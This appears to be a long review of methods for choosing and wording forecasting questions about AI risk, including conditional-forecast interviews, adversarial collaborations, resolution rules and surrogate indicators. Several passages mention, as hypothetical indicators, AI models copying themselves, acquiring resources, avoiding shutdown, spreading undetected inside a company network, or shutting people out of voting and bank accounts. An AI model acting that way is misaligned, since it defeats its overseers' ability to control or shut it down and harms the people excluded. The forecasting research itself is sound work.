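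The interview questions also had a different mix of topics. In a larger sample of 265 platform questions, 72% concerned AI capabilities or investment, compared with 59% of the interview questions. Alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) came up in 18% of the platform questions and about a third of the interview questions. For harms caused by AI, the figures were 10% and about a third. Some questions fell under more than one topic. One team member compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with the existing questions and judged that only two were already mostly or fully covered. This is good evidence that interviews find questions that crowds miss, though it doesn't show that the new questions are better.

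### How far to trust the ninefold advantage

Much of the interview questions' advantage comes from a few strong opinions. One superforecaster gave only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut people out of money, voting and so on by 2030, but would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That is 25% of the maximum VOI, so the other seven must have averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. Replacing the one extreme rating with the average of the others would cut the mean for the 2030 interview questions from about 1.2% to 0.8%, which is still roughly six times the mean for the popular ones. McCaslin and colleagues kept such ratings because an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger population. None of the differences between individual interview questions was statistically significant.

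The comparison was also uneven, because most of the interview questions had passed a filter for informativeness, while the platform questions only had to be popular. The two interview questions drawn at random from the low-ranked half scored 0.02% and 0.26%, within the range of the platform questions. Some of the ninefold advantage may therefore come from filtering, which takes far less work than interviewing. A fairer test would put a few dozen platform questions through the same one-minute round and compare those that pass. The filter was also imperfect, since the question that eventually scored 6.34% was one of the two that had dropped out at that stage.

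The main result also depends on who rated the questions. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the 11 experts put it at 17%. The experts' highest-rated question was whether there would still be no aligned AGI in 2070, which scored 14.7% with them and 0.4% with the superforecasters. A popular Metaculus question on whether AI would match human intelligence by 2040 scored 4.2% with the experts, higher than nine of the 11 interview questions they rated. An organisation whose decision-makers think like these experts might have found quite good questions by browsing Metaculus.

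The interviewees also did not represent AI experts in general. McCaslin and colleagues found them through their funders and personal networks. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, while the median expert in FRI's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put it at 3%. This matters less for generating ideas than for rating them, because anyone can have a good idea. But a group with similar views will probably miss some indicators that other experts would propose.

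The experts rated questions that resolve sooner as less informative. Questions resolving by 2030 averaged 0.63% of the maximum, and those resolving between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9% (p = .043). These ratings suggest that experts who insist on an answer by 2030 give up about nine-tenths of the information they could get by waiting. The superforecasters saw little difference, with averages of 1.2% and 1.5%.

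The raters' stated updates will remain untested until 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest repeating the method in fields where important questions resolve sooner. FRI has also run a conditional trees experiment on baseball games, which could provide a quicker test. McCaslin and colleagues put the extinction question and four of the best indicators on Metaculus in August 2024 to gather forecasts from more people. Each indicator had a pair of conditional forecasts. They suspect that long, technical questions are less fun to forecast and may attract fewer people.

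The most obvious objection to this procedure is the amount of work it takes. The team conducted two dozen interviews and wrote 75 questions, but used only 13 of them in the comparison. They would now write only one or two questions per interview, and they recommend the full procedure only for important topics with large research budgets, which seems right. A small team could run five interviews, turn the two best ideas from each into questions, and have its own decision-makers rate all ten in a little over three hours.

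### Asking opponents to search together

Rosenberg and colleagues instead drew ideas from arguments between people who disagree. Their 2023 project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The opponents were the 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics described earlier. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They summarised each other's views and then proposed indicators that would resolve by 2030.

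The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts. Participants spent about an hour on each of four questions. By the end, the worried participants' median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this convergence had little to do with the discussion, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

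Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each camp could summarise the other's best arguments well. The best indicator, the METR question, would close only about 5% of the gap, although the researchers had hoped that different expectations for the next few years would explain it.

The forecasts of Rosenberg and colleagues' example pair show why. Yael, a worried participant, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%, and Blake, a sceptic, put it at 0.2% (both names are aliases). If the question resolved yes, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow from 22.7 to 30.3 points. If it resolved no, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Yael put the chance of a yes at 31.5%, so she expected no narrowing on average. Blake put it at 15% and expected the gap to shrink to 20.9. Using FRI's compromise probability of 22%, the expected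 gap is 21.7 points. (FRI's own figure of 21.5 appears to come from applying a 5.35% reduction, measured in log scores, to the gap in points.) The two would probably move closer together, because a no is more likely and would slightly lower Yael's forecast.

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise their estimate to 1%. A question designer who wants to close that gap by 2030 therefore needs an event that the sceptic considers unlikely, and most such events won't happen.

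The camps also wanted different information. The table gives each camp's median score for five indicators resolving by 2030, again as a percentage of the maximum.

| Indicator | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| METR or a similar group finds that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
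| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

For each camp, the best question was whether people like them would change their minds. This is reasonable, since respected colleagues would presumably do so for good reasons, but a designer learns little from it about what those reasons might be. Such a question can also widen a disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the one about alignment researchers to do so by about 10% for the median pair. The researchers would probably not halve their estimates, and that outcome would make the worried person more worried without changing the sceptic's view.

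People can also agree that an event matters but disagree about whether it should raise or lower a forecast. The question about explosive growth, which ranked high with the worried group, asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Across both camps, ten people would have raised their forecasts of catastrophe after such growth, eight would have lowered them and four would not have changed them. Some thought the growth would prove that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would bring dangerous AI closer. A designer who collects only the size of each update will miss this disagreement, and a decision-maker who later sees the growth won't know whether to worry.

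The time people spend on a question can change the direction of their update. In the ten-minute round, the median worried participant put the risk at 37% if two AI disasters with rising death tolls were to occur. In the hour-long round, the figure was 17%. The researchers had rewritten the question between rounds, which may explain part of the difference. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary of the conditional trees study argued that a visible disaster could frighten governments into acting, which is consistent with the lower figure. The commenter asked why the experts in that study would be more worried after AI systems shut people out of voting or their bank accounts. FRI replied that only a handful of people had rated each question and that this kind of harm might not provoke a strong response.

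The two camps agreed more about outcomes beyond 2030. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median worried participant saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the median sceptic saw a 30% chance. But the worried camp expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, and indicators limited to 2030 could capture only a small part of it. A short survey about several target outcomes and dates, before the search for indicators, could save a designer weeks of work on indicators that miss the main disagreement.

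### Separate trees for people who disagree

Rosenberg and colleagues gave everyone the same list of questions and compared the scores. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* suggests why that may not be enough. People who disagree may think in different "primitives", the basic concepts they use to understand the world. One person may have a single idea of how competent institutions are, and treat failures by two different governments as evidence about the same thing. Another may judge each government separately, and so need an answer about each. A shared list hides this difference because it forces both people to use one set of concepts.

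The post's remedy is to draw a tree with each person and then have them forecast on each other's trees. Suppose a worried expert's tree includes progress in alignment research, and a sceptic's includes the difficulty of killing people in remote places. When they swap trees, they may disagree about how likely an event is or what it would mean, or one of them may never have considered it. The best next question is different in each case.

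The table above partly supports this argument. The camps' favourite questions barely overlapped, but the METR question was useful to both. Separate trees also require twice as many interviews and questions, and a decision-maker still needs a single set. A sensible compromise is to interview people from each camp separately, have both camps rate every question, and keep the best questions from each list along with any that score well with both camps.

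### Using language models to find questions

To cut the cost, McCaslin and colleagues proposed using language models to generate or filter questions, or paying a crowd to write them. Generating questions with a language model has had one small test, at the Manifest forecasting conference in 2023. Half the participants wrote indicators for hard questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half rated these indicators alongside ones from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that the organisers had trained for the task, without knowing which were which. Judging by the raters' forecasts, the model's indicators were on average more informative than the human ones.

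The people in that room had little time and may not have known much about the subjects, so the result doesn't show that a model can replace an hour spent interviewing an expert. But GPT-3.5 was far weaker than current models. A designer can now ask a model for several hundred indicators in an afternoon, have it remove duplicates, and ask it to argue from the worried and the sceptical side in turn. The designer could compare the two methods directly, with little extra work, by mixing the results with questions from a few interviews and hiding the source of each from the raters.

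Rating then becomes the bottleneck, since 300 questions at 20 minutes each would take one person 100 hours. A model could predict the ratings too, but even the five stand-ins, who knew the experts personally, misjudged which near-term questions the experts would find informative. Before relying on a model's ratings, a designer should compare them with the real raters' scores on a few dozen questions, including some that the model ranked low.

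## Wording a question so that it resolves and still means what was intended

An indicator often starts as a phrase such as "AI takes over software engineering". Before anyone can forecast it, a writer has to add a date, definitions, a source and rules for edge cases. These additions make the question easier to resolve, but they can move it away from what the decision-maker wanted to know.

*How to write good AI forecasting questions + Question Database* introduces a public collection of 76 questions about AI progress, which grew out of the writers' work on Metaculus. They had found that most earlier AI questions, including many of their own, failed in one of six ways.

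### Six ways for a question to fail

The examples below come from that post, but the first is a new question that uses one of the post's ambiguous terms, and the last is adapted from the post's question about the end of the world.

| Failure | AI example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Will anyone build AGI by 2030? | People use "AGI" to mean many different things. |
| Underspecification | Will a journal article find that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do? | An article might find this for business meetings but not for most other speech, and the rules don't cover that result. |
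| Spurious resolution | Will a government nationalise an AI lab by 2024? | The US government could take over General Motors to rescue its car business and acquire a self-driving research division with it. |
| Trivial pathway | When will an AI agent play Angry Birds better than any human, without hardcoded knowledge? | Few people care about the yearly contest, so the date depends on whether a rich and competent team takes an interest. |
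| Badly set threshold | When will AI be able to do 100% of jobs? | A few odd jobs, such as underwater basket weaving, could delay the answer long after AI can do the rest. |
| Reward for misreporting | Will AI wipe out humanity by 2030? | Nobody would be left to collect a reward for having predicted it. |

Better definitions can prevent a spurious resolution. The nationalisation question could require that the lab earn most of its revenue from AI, which would exclude General Motors. A trivial pathway is harder to remove, because changing a question's definitions won't give a strong team a reason to work on Angry Birds.

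The last failure comes from the scoring, because the Brier score rewards honesty only if the organiser can score the forecast whichever way the question resolves. A forecaster who gives extinction a 10% chance receives a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01 if humanity survives and no score if it doesn't. Forecasting 0% therefore gets the best score, whatever the forecaster believes. Rewording the question can't fix this, so the organiser has to use another method, such as the reciprocal scoring that Karger and colleagues proposed.

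Incentives can also affect the event itself. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus discourages questions that would tempt someone to commit a harmful act to change the answer, but it allows exceptions where the public interest is clear. A question about attacks on hospital networks would probably need such an exception.

Repairing a question can take a lot of text. One question in the database is whether a neural network will score at least 70% on a high school mathematics exam by 2021. It resolves yes if there is a credible report of that score on a set of problems that DeepMind published in 2019. It also resolves yes if a council of experts judges that a competent lab could very probably build such a model, or that a model has done equally well on another test. The council removes a trivial pathway, because the question no longer has to resolve no just from a lack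 of interest in the DeepMind problems.

### Dafoe's test for an accurate indicator

*AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford (Dafoe, 2018), gives a test that exposes trivial pathways. Let E be the important event, or something close to it, and let Y be a yes on the indicator. An accurate indicator almost always resolves yes if the event happens and no if it doesn't, so P(Y|E) and P(not Y|not E) are both near 1.

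Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% probability to E, the event that AI becomes good at planning in unfamiliar physical surroundings. The table compares three indicators of E, using invented figures. The Angry Birds question has only a 20% chance of resolving yes even if the technology exists, because a strong team probably won't enter the competition. The third indicator is a benchmark whose answers have leaked onto the internet, so a weak model has a 60% chance of passing from memory.

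| | Accurate indicator | Angry Birds | Leaked benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes if E | 95% | 20% | 95% |
| Chance of a no if not E | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Probability of E after a yes | 95% | 100% | 61% |
| Probability of E after a no | 5% | 44% | 11% |
| Share of variance removed | 81% | 11% | 18% |

If the Angry Birds question resolved yes, it would settle the matter, but the chance of that is only 10%. A no is far more likely and would barely change the forecast, because the usual reason for a no is that nobody tried. The leaked benchmark question has the opposite problem, because a yes is common but is only weak evidence.

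"Near 1" is also too loose a standard for rare events. If E has a 1% chance, a yes on the accurate indicator raises it only to 16%, because most yeses are false alarms. For a yes to raise it to even 50%, the indicator would have to resolve no about 99% of the time when E doesn't happen.

Dafoe's test is too strict for early warnings. The health service's indicator C, the attack on another country's hospitals, has only a 60% chance of resolving yes if the feared attack later happens, and an 84% chance of resolving no if it doesn't. It was still an unusually informative question. The test works best for an indicator that stands in for the event itself, such as a definition of a software engineer's job.

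### One question in three drafts

Suppose an employment ministry is deciding how many programmers to train, and its first draft of a forecasting question is "Will AI be able to do a software engineer's job by the end of 2028?"

This is what the minister wants to know, but it fails the clairvoyance test because it doesn't specify which engineer, at what cost, with how much supervision, or whether a close substitute would count. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list on Sempere's website, counts close substitutes in its definition of automated labour. Under that definition, waiters' work is automated if a restaurant replaces them with ordering screens and a counter, even though customers lose the human touch. According to the list, resolving a question with this definition might take a small research project, but Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more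 than about 15 minutes to resolve.

The second draft is: "Will an AI model solve at least 90% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro by 31 December 2027?" Each task gives a model a real project's code and a description of a change to make, then runs tests on the result. Anyone could resolve the question from a published score, and it would have been a natural choice in spring 2026 because OpenAI had just recommended the benchmark.

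OpenAI then audited the tasks, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests reject correct code because it lacks details that were not in the instructions, while others accept incomplete work. If every broken task had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 70%. The top score had already reached 80.3%, so the best model must have passed about a third of the broken tasks. A score of 90% could therefore reflect good engineering, lax tests or lucky guesses about what the tests required.

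Models may also have seen the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that, on an older benchmark of the same kind, every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem's wording, for some tasks. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro. Even a sound benchmark of this kind would leave out much of the job, such as deciding what to build and dealing with the people who want it.

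The third draft replaces the benchmark with a trial:

"By 31 December 2028, will AI systems working unaided match human engineers on 40 software jobs that each took an engineer about a month? Companies supply the jobs from private records, with the code their own engineers wrote. Senior engineers review both versions of each job without knowing which is which, and say whether they would accept each one. The question resolves yes if they accept at most four fewer AI versions than human versions."

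Private jobs make memorised answers unlikely, and because the AI is compared with people, a badly described job handicaps both. The four-job margin allows for luck. If reviewers would accept 80% of the engineers' work in the long run, and their verdicts are independent, an equally good AI would have about a 90% chance of a yes, compared with 56% without the margin. An AI whose work they would accept 60% of the time would still have a 19% chance. A larger trial would raise the 90% and lower the 19%.

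This draft recovers much of the meaning that the benchmark lost, but it is harder to resolve because reviewers have to use judgment and someone has to pay for the trial. If nobody does, the question resolves no for a reason unrelated to AI, which is the Angry Birds problem again. The ministry can avoid this by committing the money before forecasting starts. Even then, the ministry won't learn whether companies will replace their engineers, because that also depends on prices, law and demand for software.

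### Setting the threshold

Dafoe recommends asking about events that have a fairly close to 50% chance of happening in the near term, because long shots like the health service's indicator D will probably resolve no and teach us little. He makes an exception for a long shot that someone considers reasonably likely, because a yes would vindicate that person's view over everyone else's.

In AI, a threshold near 50% can soon stop being challenging. Top scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, about seven points a month. A question that set 50% as a challenging target at the start could have become trivial before the year ended. Asking for the score itself avoids this problem, because forecasters can give a range and readers can work out the probability of reaching any threshold they care about.

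If the answer to a numerical question has a theoretical limit, the writer should state that limit beside the question. In a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people forecast AI developments in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, some of them predicted scores above the theoretical maximum on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks. The maximum was about 1.82, where 1 is the level of human experts. Epoch AI suspects that these forecasters had not considered the limit, although the survey's background notes gave the figures needed to calculate it.

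Changing a threshold to bring the probability of a yes closer to 50% can also make an indicator worse, because it changes what a yes means. Suppose the health service counted any attack that shut a foreign hospital network for a day, and that such an attack was 60% likely. If a yes would raise the forecast of a week-long attack at home only from 10% to 13%, knowing the answer would remove 1.5% of the variance, compared with 11% for the original indicator, which was only 20% likely. Dafoe's advice is sound when two thresholds are about equally informative. Otherwise, the writer should calculate the value of each and give priority to a threshold at which the decision would change.

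### Named sources, and what to do when they fail

Naming a source to resolve a question prevents arguments about who is right, but the question can then turn into one about what the source reports instead of what happened. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, with rules that required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department never confirmed it, so the question resolved no.

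Question writers need to decide whether they care about the source or the fact. In its *Question Approval Checklist*, Metaculus contrasts a question about when the World Health Organization will declare the end of a pandemic, which is about the announcement, with one about whether NASA's data will show a record hot year, which is about the temperature. Metaculus assumes that a question is about the fact unless its author stresses otherwise. It also discourages questions that depend on someone using particular words, because people under pressure choose vague ones. A question about whether an AI company will "admit" to losing control of a model would have this problem.

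A no can be harder to establish than a yes. If an AI system shut down a country's hospitals, everyone would hear about it, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it hasn't happened. But a model could copy itself inside a company's network without anyone outside hearing about it, so a lack of reports there is very weak evidence. Bosse and colleagues found that AI agents made mistakes on such obscure events because they treated a lack of search results as a no. For these events, the question writer can name a register or report that would have to mention them, or explicitly ask whether the event will be disclosed instead of whether it will happen.

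A well-drafted question also states how and when to read the source. Good Judgment Open (2025), a public forecasting site, used LMArena's leaderboard of language models to resolve one question. The site specified which column to use, set the reading for about 5 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 December 2025 and explained how to break a tie. It promised only "further instructions" if LMArena changed how it presented the data. With that clause, the question can still resolve after such a change, but forecasters can't know in advance what the new instructions will be.

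Sources for AI questions change often. The AI Digest survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating for the risk of AI persuasion from medium to high, and the median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, and the question resolved "N/A". The writers could have copied OpenAI's definition of high risk into the question and asked whether any model met it. Someone would then have had to judge the evidence, but the question would not have depended on OpenAI keeping the category. The organisers did resolve the RE-Bench question, at 1.13, but they relied on a test of one model on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI notes that stronger, untested models might have scored higher.

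Scores on the same benchmark can also shift when the test setup changes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and notes a major upgrade in February 2026 to the software that runs the models. A jump in scores that month could come partly from the upgrade. A question that relies on such a page should specify the version of the test and whether results from a new setup count.

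Metaculus advises writers to plan for a source that stops publishing. Writers usually name a second source, but it may have the same weakness as the first. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew that recommendation on 8 July. A question that named SWE-Bench Pro as its fallback would have lost both sources in under five months. Both benchmarks drew their tasks from past changes to software projects, so they shared faults. A better fallback would measure the same ability by another method. The rules should also specify when to switch to the fallback and when to annul the question instead.

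### When precision makes a question less relevant

Precise wording does harm when it specifies a detail that the decision-maker doesn't care about. Suppose a company wants to know whether US law will require safety tests for AI models, and asks whether Congress will pass one particular bill. Congress could instead put the same text into a defence bill, and the question would then resolve no even though the company would have to start testing. Asking whether any federal law will impose the requirement covers both routes, but somebody must then decide whether a weaker requirement counts.

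The details of a question can also become outdated. About 1,700 people have forecast when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general AI system" in a Metaculus question. In 2026 their median date was June 2028. One condition is that the system pass a Turing test (in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human) of the kind that would have earned silver in the Loebner Prize, a contest that no longer runs. Someone who reads only the headline may take 2028 as the forecast for general AI, but the date may partly reflect how long it will take for anyone to run an outdated set of tests. Another Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, depended on the contest itself and resolved as ambiguous.

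One remedy is to ask several narrow questions. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* uses the example of whether the driverless-taxi company Waymo will "expand to London". That could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these might come months apart. A regulator may care most about the permit and a taxi firm about the passenger, so three separate questions would serve them better than one. The employment ministry could likewise ask about its trial, the price of AI engineering work and the number of programmers in employment. If the trial succeeded and employment still rose, the ministry would see both results, which a single question about "automation" could not capture.

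A broad question works better when several unlikely events would call for the same response. McCaslin and colleagues combined five kinds of exclusion by AI systems into one question. One was freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, and another was keeping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens out of a national election. If five such events were independent and each had a 2% chance, the combined question would have a 9.6% chance of resolving yes. Five separate questions would take more of the forecasters' time, and all five would probably resolve no.

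Long lists of conditions also have a drawback. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) examines 529,408 contracts from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Traders disputed 1,634 of them, or 0.31%. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules went with 23% higher odds of a dispute, so rules three grades harder would have a dispute rate of nearly 0.6%. Contracts with clauses for edge cases also had more disputes, probably because writers add such clauses when they expect trouble. Among contracts with these clauses, those that covered edge cases more completely had fewer disputes. These are correlations, but they support writing the main rule in plain language and covering the difficult cases thoroughly below it.

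### How well language models write questions

The most sceptical recent assessment of AI-written questions comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok a detailed prompt asking for questions about the war in Ukraine. ChatGPT favoured questions about United Nations action, although Russia has a veto in the Security Council. Gemini's questions depended on exact casualty figures and troop positions being available. Claude's used a 50% threshold for sanctions without specifying how to measure them, and Grok's could often resolve only long after the fighting had ended.

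These faults are real, but the test provides little evidence of how common they are. Adler gives no scores, no count of good and bad questions, and no comparison with human drafts. He leads Good Judgment's question team and says that he is "not indifferent" to the prospect of AI replacing him. Good Judgment has since used the result commercially, citing it in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* as a reason not to rely on FRI's ranking of AI forecasters, which leaves out the work of choosing questions. In *Not So Fast*, the company says it also uses AI for tasks that include question generation, with people always involved in work for clients.

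Bosse and colleagues reached a more favourable result by adding research and filtering. They work for FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting tools, so they have an opposing interest. Their agents searched the web before drafting, because models without research tended to invent sources or ask about events that organisers had already postponed. Other agents then rejected any draft they did not rate "great" for both quality and clarity. This filter and the removal of duplicates left 1,499 of 14,073 drafts. Outside forecasters accepted about 75% of a sample of 149, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed. In a hand-checked sample of 100, two questions had to be annulled because their named sources did not publish the required data.

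The filters did not catch every kind of dull question. Many drafts asked whether an institution would carry out an announced plan within three months. Almost all of these resolved no, because large institutions move slowly. A forecaster could do well on them by learning that one rule.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) also filtered heavily, keeping 302 of 1,000 questions written by an OpenAI model. Some failed only because their dates did not suit the test, so the share kept understates the model's skill. Adler's results and those of Bosse and colleagues can both be right, because Adler looked at what models wrote from one prompt, while Bosse and colleagues measured what survived a demanding selection. Both used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A fairer test would use a blind rating like the one at the Manifest conference, but rate how clear the drafts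 are.

Models may be more useful for finding faults in questions than for writing them. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 tasks, and experienced engineers judged 249 of them broken. Instructions for a coding task resemble resolution rules, since both can omit a requirement that the grader later applies. The engineers did not review the unflagged tasks, so the audit doesn't show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

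Predicting which questions will be disputed is harder. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found that language models could not reliably identify, from the rules alone, which contracts on the betting site Polymarket people would later dispute. Once a dispute had begun, models with web access agreed with the final ruling 89.58% of the time. The difference makes sense because a dispute usually requires both a gap in the rules and an event that exposes it. A question writer can look for such gaps by asking a model to invent a dozen news stories that would make the answer doubtful, then checking how the rules would resolve each one.

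## Using near-term indicators for distant outcomes

A well-worded question about 2027 should have a clear answer in 2027. People planning for 2040 hope to use that answer to judge where AI is heading and which forecasters to believe. If models pass a hard test early, mass automation may be nearer too, and a forecaster who expected the result may deserve more trust about 2040 than one who didn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away for both reasons.

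A near-term indicator can be good evidence about a distant outcome even if skill at predicting the indicator doesn't carry over to the outcome, and the reverse can also happen. For example, chip sales might be a good sign of how soon powerful AI will arrive, while the people who predict sales best know nothing about whether it will be safe. A question designer therefore needs separate evidence that the indicator is informative and that the skill carries over.

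### When a short-run measure can stand in for a long-run one

Medical researchers have worked on the first problem for decades. A trial of a drug for a chronic disease may take many years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers sometimes measure a surrogate outcome they can observe sooner, such as tumour size. *Model-free Approach to Evaluate a Censored Intermediate Outcome as a Surrogate* (2024) warns that doctors relying on a surrogate may conclude that a useless drug works, or that a useful one doesn't.

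In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. As *Evaluating Surrogate Marker Information using Censored Data* (2016) puts it, a test for the treatment's effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for its effect on the real outcome. Let A be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the real outcome. Statisticians usually express the criterion as

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S).

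Once you know S, in other words, learning which treatment someone received tells you nothing more about Y.

The employment ministry from the previous section could easily break this rule. Suppose 40% of past models that scored 80% on a coding benchmark could also do a month of an engineer's work unaided. Developers then start training models on problems like those in the benchmark, and only 10% of the new models that score 80% can do the work. The chance that a model with this score can do the work now depends on how developers trained it. A ministry relying on the old record would put that chance at 40% for the new models, which is four times too high.

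*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives two requirements for Prentice's condition. The treatment's whole effect on the long-run outcome must pass through the short-run measure, and no hidden cause may influence both the measure and the outcome. One measure rarely captures the whole effect, so economists combine several into a surrogate index. They use past data to estimate the average long-run outcome for each combination of short-run results, then apply that estimate to a new case. This also requires the same short-run results to lead to the same long-run outcomes in the new case as in the old data, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) calls comparability.

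Online platforms use these methods constantly, because they care about users' behaviour over months or years but usually run experiments for days or weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 15 platforms. Short-run results usually predicted long-run results well. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months. Platforms often struggled to find a better predictor than the short-run version of the outcome they cared about.

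A near-term indicator can sometimes improve while the distant outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, and the filters against clickbait mattered most. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than users who still had the filters. Clicks normally predict loyalty because people who like a site tend to click more and stay longer, but clickbait increases clicks without making people like the site more.

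### Why AI strains these conditions

A platform can learn which short-run measures work by comparing them with long-run outcomes from many past experiments, but few platforms have run enough long experiments to do this well. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a good long-run experiment. AI forecasters have only one history to learn from, and it doesn't yet include the outcomes they most want to predict, so nobody can estimate from past cases how often a given benchmark score leads to a catastrophe by 2100.

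No single measure captures the whole effect of better AI. Whether a more capable model causes harm depends on who can use it, what the law allows and how well its targets defend themselves, and a benchmark score measures none of these. An indicator and an outcome can also share a hidden cause. Heavy investment raises benchmark scores and also pays for data centres and sales staff, so scores and adoption can rise together even if the scores have little to do with what customers want.

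Comparability is probably the weakest condition. On the platforms, simple short-run measures may work poorly when a company launches a new product or radically changes an old one, and the distant outcomes in AI forecasting usually involve systems very different from today's. Karger and colleagues, in their example about explosive growth, defined "strong at software engineering" as scoring above 70% on a set of coding problems called APPS. A large update when a model passes that threshold makes sense if the model is close to doing engineers' jobs, but is much less justified if developers have learned to train models for such problems.

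A forecaster can sometimes use an indicator that doesn't meet Prentice's condition. A barometer predicts rain without causing it because a hidden common cause, the weather system, affects both. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes counterexamples in which a surrogate reliably predicts a treatment's effect but fails another well-known causal criterion, and others in which it meets the criterion but is useless for prediction. The causal conditions become essential when someone acts on the indicator, because moving the barometer's needle by hand doesn't change the weather. AI companies constantly act on benchmark scores by competing to raise them. If a government judged a safety law by its effect on one published score, that score could likewise improve without safety improving.

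### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust?

The best test so far of the second hope is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, about half were superforecasters and half were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged the groups, and everyone debated and forecast again.

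*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) reports that experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%. Four months of discussion did little to resolve this disagreement, so the organisers hoped that accuracy on the shorter-term questions might help.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on each of four AI tests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The last row covers gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July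 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The ratios show how strongly each result favours the experts, treating each group as one forecaster. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But rapid improvement in language models drove all four. If that was one surprise, the evidence is closer to that from a single row of the table, between 2 and 4 to 1.

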